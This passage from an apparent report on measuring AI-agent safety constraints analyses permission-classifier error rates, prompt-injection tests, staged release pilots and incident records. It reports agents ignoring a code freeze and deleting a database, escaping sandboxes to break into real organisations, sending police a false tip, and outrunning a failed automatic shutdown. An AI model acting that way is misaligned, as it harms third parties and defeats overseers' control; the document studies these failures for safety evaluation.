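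A new model is a harder case because, even if the layer is identical, the assessor would have to argue that the new agent's attempts at forbidden actions are no more likely to get through. A more capable agent may be better at finding ways around the layer, so the argument that newer models are safer could fail where the constraint matters most.

### HIP-LLM, a reliability model for language models

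*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies several of these ideas to language models. Its method, HIP-LLM, estimates the probability that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile.

The method divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and then into subdomains. Results in one subdomain inform the estimates for others in the same domain, which helps when data are scarce. The assessor supplies ranges instead of exact values for the prior, so the result is also a range. The method then combines the subdomain estimates, weighted by how often each subdomain occurs in use.

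Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no field data on how often each kind of task occurs, so they imitated an operational profile by weighting four public benchmarks by size. This made 85 percent of the tasks reading comprehension and 15 percent coding. They say such weights are unsuitable for real deployments.

With these weights, Claude Sonnet 4.5's reported scores average about 81 percent, but for a user who does equal amounts of coding and reading, they average about 68 percent. If tasks are independent, the chance of completing ten in a row is about 12 percent at the first average and 2 percent at the second. The GPT-4o reading scores that Zhao cites also come from this study, and other models' scores were less uneven. As the share of the harder reading test rises from 10 to 90 percent, GPT-4o's average falls from 87 to 59 percent, while Sonnet 4.5's falls from 89 to 85 percent.

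HIP-LLM was also tested on artificial data with a known success rate of 58.6 percent. With the smaller samples and weights based on dataset size, its central estimates ranged from 57.1 to 57.5 percent, and a much simpler Bayesian model gave 57.3 percent. In this test, HIP-LLM did not correct for the wrong mix of tasks.

HIP-LLM assumes that each task starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore exclude agents, whose earlier actions affect later ones. A coded check that judges each tool call separately comes closer to meeting the assumption, but one that tracks where data came from, as Airlock does, keeps information from earlier calls.

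## Measurements taken in live use: trials, staged release and operating logs

An upper bound on a constraint's failure rate is only as reliable as the count of occasions on which the constraint had to act, and counting them in real use avoids many of the doubts about simulated tasks. Operators can randomly assign real sessions to different protections, run a constraint on real traffic without enforcing its decisions, release a system in stages under human review, or read the logs of ordinary operation. Random assignment is best at separating the constraint's effect from other influences, and ordinary logs are worst.

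### Random assignment

In a randomised comparison, an operator randomly assigns users or sessions to run with or without the constraint. On average, both groups then have the same mix of tasks, users and models, so any difference in harm or completed work beyond sampling error comes from the constraint. The operator can avoid leaving anyone unprotected by comparing two protections, such as approval by the user and approval by an automatic check.

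A trial comparing two protections has to be large. Suppose one session in 1,000 ends in serious harm under one protection and one in 2,000 under the other. The operator would need about 47,000 sessions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The maker of a popular coding agent could collect that many by moving accounts to a new default in random order, but a single team probably could not.

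Anthropic and OpenAI have published evaluations of the permission checks in their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, but none includes a randomised trial in production. The closest is a controlled study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code traditionally asks the user to approve each command. In auto mode, a separate language model, the classifier, allows or blocks commands instead.

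Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same ones (89 percent). Anthropic's totals give this breakdown:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
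|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The gap is too large to be chance, and both sides judged the same commands, so a difference in difficulty can't explain it. But the testers were not protecting their own code, and they might have read more carefully if they had been. The study also counted only missed violations, so it can't show how many harmless commands either side would block. Willison points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode.

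The breakdown also suggests that an operator who used both protections would block few more commands than with auto mode alone, since adding the testers' blocks to auto mode's would have raised the total only from 937 to 943. Testers blocked about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5 percent of those it allowed. People and the classifier apparently tended to miss the same commands, as one would expect from Littlewood and Strigini's argument about difficult inputs.

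### Shadow running

In shadow running, a check receives real traffic and records its decisions, but they have no effect. Operators can therefore test it on the real mix of requests without the risk that a bad design disrupts anyone's work. They can compare the recorded decisions with what users approved and with any harm that followed.

A shadow run can't show what an agent does after a block, because the check blocks nothing. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the denials in OpenAI's internal use. A shadow run would have recorded those denials but not the alternatives. It would also miss an agent that responded to a block by taking a more harmful route.

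A check's results in observing mode apply to enforcement only if the check stays in the same place in the software once it starts enforcing. The policy plugin that Xia and colleagues tested on DeepSeek Harness did not, so even a perfect record in observing mode would have been no evidence that it would enforce the policy reliably.

Replaying recorded actions through a check is similar to shadow running. OpenAI did this for Auto-review, in which a second agent decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues replayed requests that users had approved in internal work in March 2026, and Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of them. This is good evidence that the check rarely blocks requests users would approve, but weaker evidence about safety, because a user's approval doesn't reliably show that a request is safe. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts,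 and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous ones. If a user and Auto-review both approved a dangerous request, the comparison would count it as a success.

### Error rates on real and synthetic cases

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates on recorded and invented actions. In auto mode, read-only tools and edits inside the project folder run without a check. Most other actions go to a classifier, which reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier, and an instruction planted in a web page never reaches it.

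The classifier works in two passes. A fast first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass rechecks only what the first one blocked. The second pass cut the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent, but it raised the share of real dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 percent.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test that gave much worse results. Researchers built 128 scenarios from routine jobs such as deleting old code branches and restarting services. They varied how precisely the user phrased the request, how much the action could affect, and how risky it was. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, labelled the resulting 253 actions as dangerous or safe, with some human verification.

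| Check | Cases | Number of cases | Missed violations | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Not reported | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% | Not applicable |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| Auto mode | Synthetic stress test | 142 dangerous, 111 safe | 81.0% | 19.8% |
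| Auto-review | Real requests that users had approved | Not published | Not reported | 0.9% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request | Not published | 9.7% | Not applicable |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | Not published | 0.7% | Not applicable |

The 17 percent miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday use, but also among the least certain. With 52 cases, the 95 percent interval is roughly 9 to 30 percent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those are subtler, the true miss rate could be higher.

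In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the dangerous action but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history. Synthetic data leaks are probably easier to judge, because people rarely want secrets sent to an unknown address.

Part of the stress test's 81 percent comes from actions the classifier never checked. Only 160 of the 253 actions reached it, and the published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed violations were among the other 93. A better classifier would not have caught those 51, because the system did not meet Anderson's second condition, which requires invoking the classifier on every action. The 81 percent also doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary work, because the scenarios were deliberately ambiguous and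 a judge with a stricter idea of consent would find more violations.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the auto mode classifier, whose miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent across the shared attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never saw. The earlier figure of 17 percent may therefore no longer describe the current version, but nobody has published a new figure for real actions of that kind.

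A comparison with the permission check switched off shows how much of a good result is due to the model rather than the check. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. But with no permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The check made a clear difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was easier to attack. Attacks succeeded in 19.03 percent of attempts with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review.

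None of the 720 attempts succeeded, which would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.42 percent if the attempts were independent. But each scenario was run ten times, and if those runs always had the same outcome, the limit would be 4.1 percent.

### Staged release: an AI that prescribes acne treatment

In a staged release, an operator gives a system a small share of the work, or little freedom, and increases it as the system's track record grows. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic updated its research agent by running the old and new versions side by side and gradually shifting traffic to the new one. Anthropic did this to avoid interrupting tasks in progress, but a gradual shift also lets an operator stop a bad version before it reaches everyone.

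Utah is using staged release to test an AI that prescribes acne treatments. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that adults can get a first prescription through an app from Nolla Health without visiting a doctor. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not cover severe acne. The pilot runs for a year, until October 5, 2027.

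Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. In the third, physicians check a sample each week. If the 500 include the first 100, the second stage adds 400 new patients. With one prescription per patient and no serious errors, the zero-failure formula gives these limits:

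| Stage | Prescriptions reviewed | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each prescription | 100 | 2.95% |
| Daily review afterwards | 400 | 0.75% |
| The same, if the stage adds 500 patients | 500 | 0.60% |
| Weekly sample, assuming 20 prescriptions | 20 in a week | 13.9% for that week |

These limits concern unsuitable choices from the list. If the software offers only the listed treatments, the system cannot choose an oral drug, and a thousand correct prescriptions would add little evidence that the software enforces the list. The pilot mainly tests whether the rule prevents the harm, meaning whether prescriptions are acceptable when the system can choose only from this list.

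The first stage is unlikely to finish without errors if every disagreement counts as one. Nolla Health states that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases. At 96 percent, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is about 2 percent. Four disagreements in 100 cases would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 9 percent. Many disagreements may reflect a preference between two reasonable creams, so the reviewers need to count serious errors separately, using a definition fixed in advance.

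Review before action also makes it harder to measure the AI's own reliability. If a physician corrects a bad prescription, the patient never receives it, so the absence of harm reflects the AI and the physician together. The physician's corrections are then the most useful data about the AI, provided someone records them. But a physician who sees the AI's proposal first may accept a treatment they would not have chosen themselves. Asking some physicians to choose before they see the AI's answer would give a better measure of agreement.

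A physician and an AI that rely on the same photographs and answers may both approve the wrong treatment if the patient forgets to mention an allergy. Only a follow-up with the patient would reveal the error. In the second stage, prescriptions take effect without a physician's approval for the first time, so this stage comes closest to measuring the system as it will operate.

The weekly samples provide the least protection against a sudden change. If an update made 5 percent of prescriptions wrong, a sample of 20 would contain no wrong prescriptions in about 36 percent of weeks, and the system would keep issuing them. Error-free samples from several weeks could be combined into a larger one, but only if the system stayed the same throughout. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that pilots of this kind make human review episodic instead of continuous. The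 calculation supports that concern for the period after an update, when a temporary return to full review would be sensible.

The pilot's legal terms address another weakness, which is that the company has a role in judging its own product. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows state-vetted auditors to receive anonymised data for statistical validation. All parties must consent in writing to any change to the approved proposal, which includes the safety protocol. The agreement also specifies that the state does not endorse the technology.

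An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, but not issue new ones. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for physicians to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that after five months the AI had recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations.

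Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals that its AI recommended and agreed with 91 percent of them, so a zero-failure calculation can't be used for agreement. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes, however, that the reported incidents ranged only from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. The 91 percent figure doesn't cover patients whom the AI wrongly refused, who are false blocks and need to be counted separately. The state has started an independent review.

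### What ordinary logs can measure

Logs are the best evidence on whether a constraint is switched on, though they have no comparison group and usually don't record whether each decision was right. Anthropic's usage data show that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled. Benchmarks of the permission prompt don't apply to those sessions. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules let the agent run any Python or Node program. Trębacz and colleagues likewise found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python".

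Logs are also a good measure of how often constraints interrupt users. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut the number of permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use, but gives no error rate. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and Auto-review examined the other 720. It denied seven, and only three of those denials led Codex to stop and ask the user, so interruptions fell from 720 to three. The snapshot does not include a count of harmful actions among the 713 that Auto-review approved or among those inside the sandbox.

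A count of denials is even harder to interpret, because it can include harmless actions blocked by mistake. At the software company Gusto, auto mode denied at least one action in about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May 2026, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10 percent chance of at least one denial, so false blocks alone could produce Gusto's figure.

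Repeated attempts can also inflate the count of blocked violations. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a laboratory test of coding agents in which an enforced gate denied requests in five of 90 steps. In one of those steps, it denied the same request seven times as the agent tried one credential after another. A log would show seven blocked violations, although the agent was making only one demand. Wu and colleagues distinguish between selecting, authorising, executing and later verifying an action. It would be much easier to calculate a failure rate from a log that recorded these stages separately and linked retries to the original attempt.

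From May to June 2026, Anthropic tried to measure harm in production by examining sessions that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of flagged sessions in auto mode.

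This evidence comes from real work, but the comparison is weak. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the safety system flagged every harmful one. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked commands make a flag more likely, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though both modes were equally safe. Publishing the total number of sessions and the number flagged in each mode would let readers check for this. Randomly assigning users to modes would also remove the differences between the groups.

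### Two longer field records

Waymo's driverless taxis operate under an architectural constraint, because their software confines them to a permitted area. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares the taxis' crashes up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The taxis had 85 percent fewer crashes per mile with a suspected serious injury (95 percent interval, 39 to 99 percent) and 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (87 to 99 percent). By September 2025, Waymo's published record covered 127 million miles.

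The record is fairly strong evidence that the whole system has fewer serious crashes than people driving in the same places. It doesn't show how much the permitted area contributes, because Waymo has no comparable taxis operating without one. The researchers work for Waymo, and their comparison depends on a correction for human crashes that nobody reports to the police. The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a lower crash rate than that average doesn't show that the taxis are safer than a careful driver in a new car. Even 127 million miles is too few to show that the taxis cause fewer deaths, by the calculation given earlier for the US fatality rate.

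The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting in 2014, offers more direct evidence about a single protection. The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The designers ranked doing no harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions, so the system waits until the last moment to act, which keeps unnecessary interventions rare.

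In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system recovered the diving aircraft. This case is convincing without a control group because an aircraft diving under an unconscious pilot would otherwise have hit the ground. By 2019, the Air Force and its partners credited the system with saving at least seven pilots. Calculating its reliability would also require the number of occasions on which it should have acted, including any crash it failed to prevent.

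Claims that an enforcement layer prevented harm are less certain. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped an agent from killing processes across roughly 2,000 units of running software, and also stopped queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Harm seems likely without auto mode, but another safeguard might have stopped the commands, or the jobs might have restarted from a saved copy.

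Waymo already counts miles and air forces already count flight hours, so both vehicle records have a denominator that doesn't depend on the safety system detecting a problem. Serious crashes are also hard to overlook, because they leave wreckage and injured people, and outside authorities investigate them. Most agent deployments have no agreed unit of exposure. A million tool calls may include thousands of forbidden attempts or none, and a leaked password may go unnoticed for months. Database deletions are easier to measure, because the database's own log can record every deletion, whichever route the agent took, and a comparison with backups can reveal missing data that should still be there.

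## Incident reports, interviews and surveys: what operators say happened

Agent deployments have no agreed unit of use against which to count failures, so most public knowledge of how constraints perform in operation comes from operators' own accounts. These include companies' incident reports and developers' answers to researchers' questions about what they have built. The accounts describe real systems and often identify the part that failed, which an average score cannot do.

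### What a single incident can prove

One incident is enough to refute the claim that something cannot happen. If an operator believes that no agent in a test environment can reach the internet, a single agent that reaches it proves the operator wrong.

Incident reports alone do not give a failure rate, because a rate also requires the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened. A hundred incidents would mean a rate of 1 in 100 over 10,000 occasions, and 1 in a million over 100 million. Collecting more incidents does not supply that number, and even a corpus of 147 incidents lacks it.

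In July 2025, Replit's agent ignored a code freeze and deleted a production database. The freeze was only an instruction, and no architectural constraint blocked the agent's access to the database. The deletion is therefore good evidence against relying on instructions, but it doesn't show whether architectural constraints are reliable.

### A closed environment that was open

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which a constraint was specified but not actually in place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three, which happened in exercises that test how well a model can break into computers. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information from a target machine. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, and the test environment, which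 an outside company, Irregular, had built, was supposed to block that access. A misconfiguration left the environment online, and neither company knew.

Claude models then gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a harmful software package that Claude had published stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

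Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Two specialist companies believed for months that network isolation was in place when it wasn't, so the incidents are not evidence that isolation fails when it is in place. Xia and colleagues found that routine operations can silently remove a working protection. An operator who checks only the plan would miss either problem.

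In its July report, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six that led to a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. That is the rate of break-ins, not the rate at which the isolation failed. The isolation failed in every run where the environment was online by mistake, including runs in which Claude never looked beyond its intended target. Calculating the isolation's failure rate would require the number of runs that were supposed to be isolated and the number of those that were online.

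The incidents are also not independent. All four happened in environments from the same supplier, and four of the seven runs were repeats of one exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular also found a case in which OpenAI's models, which had internet access by mistake, broke into a real website that shared its name with the fictional company in the exercise. One of Anthropic's incidents fits the same description. The two laboratories may therefore have reported the same fault at a shared supplier, so adding up their incidents could count it twice.

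Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed within six weeks. In July, it considered them more an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that the real internet was part of the simulation. In September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had tended to disregard signs that the internet was real, and that its claims about what Claude believed had been too strong. Its finding that the environment was online did not change. Early incident reports are probably more reliable about which component failed than about why the model acted as it did.

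### Why a quiet log is weak evidence

Before July 23, 2026, Anthropic's records showed no incidents in these exercises, just as they would have if the isolation had been perfect. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic could at first reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. Anthropic's first review overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts, which included the January incident, in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The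 wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

That result is much better evidence than an empty log because it tested the search on known incidents, but there were only four. By the zero-failure formula, a search that misses 53 percent of such incidents would still find all four 5 percent of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like, so the search may be worse at finding incidents that look different.

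A monitor can also make the same mistake as the model it watches. Anthropic later tested several monitors on the first three incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. But a set of monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the harmful software package, the incident Anthropic considers most concerning, because they accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated.

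Detection was slow in a less serious case too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes models submitting a sensitive form, reaching data behind a fee, and getting around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, used the form to send police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms.

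Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the tip to July 18. The police said their system had flagged the tip as spam and nobody had investigated it, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic has since, in effect, replaced an incomplete list of instructions with an architectural constraint. It has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

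### An automatic shutdown that did not fire

OpenAI's monitoring was much faster in an incident on September 20, but the next safeguard failed. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an agent in a closed training environment reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network filter. The monitoring raised an alert roughly 12 minutes after the first query got through, and an employee acknowledged it within another three minutes. The software should then have stopped the training run automatically, but it didn't, and employees had to end the run manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

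An automatic shutdown acts only after an alert fires. If no alert has fired, months without a recorded failure are no evidence that the shutdown would stop a run. Operators can test it by triggering it on purpose. If 59 independent drills all succeeded, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be about 5 percent. Stan notes that California's governor signed an order on September 18 telling state officials to promote a shutdown mechanism for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

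Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI announced better security for its test environments on August 18, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI reported no further unauthorised internet access until the September escape. That month without reports was consistent with a complete repair, but a gap remained.

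These incidents involve very different failures:

| Incident | What was supposed to prevent it | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | An instruction not to make changes | The agent did not follow it |
| Anthropic, four incidents disclosed in July and September 2026 | Isolation from the internet | A misconfiguration left the environment online |
| Anthropic, police form, July 2026 | A list of prohibited actions in the instructions | The list did not cover submitting forms |
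| OpenAI, Hugging Face, July 2026 | An isolated test environment | The software had a previously unknown flaw |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A network filter, backed by an automatic shutdown | The filter had a gap and the shutdown did not fire |

Only the two OpenAI incidents show an architectural constraint failing while it was in force. They show that an agent could get out of those environments. They don't show how often such environments fail, or that constraints in general are less reliable than the alternatives.

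### Incident counts as leads

The public learns of an incident only if it leaves a trace, someone finds the trace, and someone decides to publish. Each step can distort the count, a problem known as reporting bias. This can make a careful company look worse than a careless one, because the company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will find more to report.

Companies also choose much of what they disclose. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary reporting scheme on September 16, 2026, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Kahn writes that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of incidents since July in which agents being tested took unauthorised actions on the internet. The six reports and the dozens of incidents are counts of different things, and neither is a total.

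Outsiders have found other incidents. Infosecurity Magazine describes a report by Nightingale Collective, which found about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. OpenAI confirmed the incident. The research firm Transluce also found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when Kahn's article appeared, so the case shouldn't be counted yet.

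It is also unclear what to count as one incident. In the July attack, thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and hundreds took part in attacking Hugging Face. That could be one incident, hundreds or thousands. Incentives can also affect the count, since a developer benefits from a low number and a company selling protection benefits from a high one.

Incident reports are much more useful for showing operators what to check than for measuring how often failures happen. The September report gives other operators reason to check their network filters and test their automatic shutdowns, however rare such failures are. But if the number of reports doubled in a year, agents might be escaping more often, or there might be more agents, better monitoring or a new disclosure policy.

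### A count with a denominator

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. That is a rate of 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 15 percent if the runs were independent. Another tester could repeat the test with a new model or an added safeguard to see whether the rate changes.

This figure, however, measures how often models overstepped their authority when they were online, not how often an architectural constraint failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so there was no isolation to fail. The model was also running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

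The rate of attempted violations could help someone plan a test of a constraint, because it indicates how often the constraint would have to act. If 8.2 percent of runs include an attempt at a forbidden action, about 820 of every 10,000 similar runs would test whether an enforcement layer misses violations.

The number of actions is harder to interpret than the number of runs. According to Axios, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers said that all 19 came from "a few connected behaviors" and were not separate cases, so the counts don't show how much more likely one model is to overstep than the other. Comparing them would require the number of runs for each model and the number of those runs in which anything went wrong.

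### What developers say about agents in production

Researchers can also ask operators directly, including those whose systems have never had a public incident. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the agents were in production and six were in pilot use. Each interview lasted 30 to 90 minutes and covered the system's architecture, how the team evaluated it and what made deployment difficult. At least three researchers independently coded the notes from each interview.

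They also ran an online survey of 47 questions, all optional, and received 306 valid responses from people who build agents. Their main analysis uses the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Since people could skip questions, the best-known results have different and smaller bases:

| Finding | Who answered | Share | 95% interval, if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a human intervenes | 60 survey respondents | 68% | 56–79% |
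| The team relies mainly on human evaluation | 31 survey respondents | 74% | 57–86% |
| The team uses no formal benchmark | 20 interviewed teams | 75% | 53–89% |

Respondents could choose more than one evaluation method, so the 74 percent includes everyone who used human evaluation, whether alone or with other methods. Fifty-two percent used a language model as a judge, 42 percent used fixed rules, and many combined methods. The teams without formal benchmarks relied on user feedback, monitoring in production, and A/B tests, which give different users different versions.

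Interviewees describe many architectural constraints. One agent investigates faults in running software and writes reports for engineers, but cannot change the software itself. Some teams let agents act only through an intermediate layer that hides the details of the production system, or give an agent the same permissions as its user. Agents with write access first work in a sandbox, where their changes must pass rule-based checks. Sixteen of the 20 agents follow a workflow that developers laid out in advance, and only one explores freely, inside a sandbox.

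Performance, including reliability, was the top development priority for 38 percent of survey respondents, compared with 17 percent for compliance. Pan and colleagues argue that teams get agents into production despite persistent reliability problems by restricting what the agents can do and where, and so achieve reliability more through the design of the whole system than through better models.

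### Why the credit may belong elsewhere

The study can't establish this conclusion, though it fits the argument for architectural constraints well. Pan and colleagues use the standard engineering definition of reliability, but their evidence is what developers said about their methods. It includes no failure rates for agents with and without a constraint. The developers may be right about what made their systems reliable, but they were using other safeguards at the same time.

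Any of several things could explain a good record. Most of the agents have well-defined tasks, which developers have broken into fixed steps. Human experts commonly check the output before anyone acts on it. About half of the surveyed agents serve the company's own employees, who can easily spot and report mistakes. Two thirds are allowed to take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for checking.

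Suppose one team's constrained agent makes a serious error in 2 percent of its simple tasks, and reviewers catch nine of every ten errors. An error then reaches someone in 0.2 percent of tasks. Another team's unconstrained agent does harder work without reviewers and makes a serious error in 10 percent of tasks. The first team's rate of errors that reach someone is 50 times lower. The easier tasks account for a factor of five and the reviewers for a factor of ten, so the constraint may have contributed nothing.

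The comparison could also understate the benefit of constraints. Pan and colleagues found that agents serving outside customers had especially restricted workflows because mistakes there had more serious consequences. If teams put their strictest constraints on their riskiest agents, constrained agents could have worse records than unconstrained ones even if the constraints help.

"Constraint" also covers more in these interviews than in the definition used here. Teams said they limit agents through prompts as well as by withholding tools, but prompts are instructions, which the definition excludes. A report that an agent takes at most ten steps also doesn't show whether software stops it at the tenth or the task is finished by then.

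Operators may not know how reliable their systems are. Compilers and test suites can quickly check a coding agent's work, but most of the agents in the interviews had no comparable check. An insurance agent's mistakes, for example, may show up only later, as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. A team could sincerely describe such an agent as reliable before discovering its errors.

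The interviews still help show how systems fail. Seven teams lacked tests that covered their agent's work and relied on expert review while they built them. Some teams found that upgrading to a newer model broke a working agent, so they kept the old model running alongside the new one. A benchmark that tests one version at a time would not reveal this problem. The interviews can't show how common such problems are, but they give researchers specific failures to measure.

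### The systems nobody interviewed

Pan and colleagues' main analysis covers only agents that reached production or a pilot, which creates survivorship bias. Sixteen of 20 agents (80 percent) followed a predefined workflow. If 80 percent of abandoned agents did too, having such a workflow would not help predict which projects succeed.

The survey allows a partial comparison because it also covered research prototypes, which take substantially more steps without a human than deployed agents do. Pan and colleagues interpret this as developers reducing autonomy when they deploy. That is plausible, but a prototype is not a failed product, and a company could require human checks whether or not they improve reliability.

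Pan and colleagues acknowledge several other biases in their sample:

- The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, with a few in Europe.
- Company policy determined who could accept an interview.
- Survey respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks.
- The answers come from several months of 2025, in a field that changes quickly.

The researchers also began by interviewing teams they already knew at major technology companies, then expanded from there. Pan and colleagues therefore present their findings as qualitative evidence of how teams approach deployment rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The intervals in the table above don't account for any of these biases, so the real uncertainty is larger. Many of the interviewed teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, and the ten-step figure may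 already be out of date. The researchers are now working on direct audits of deployed systems, which would depend less on what developers remember and choose to share.

Conference talks are more strongly biased in the same way. For *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype*, Su, Esposito and colleagues (2026) collected 234 talks by practitioners from September 2024 to September 2025 and analysed the 138 that met their criteria. They used a language model to extract statements about architecture from the transcripts and kept only the statements that at least two of three other models confirmed. Two of the researchers then reviewed the results.

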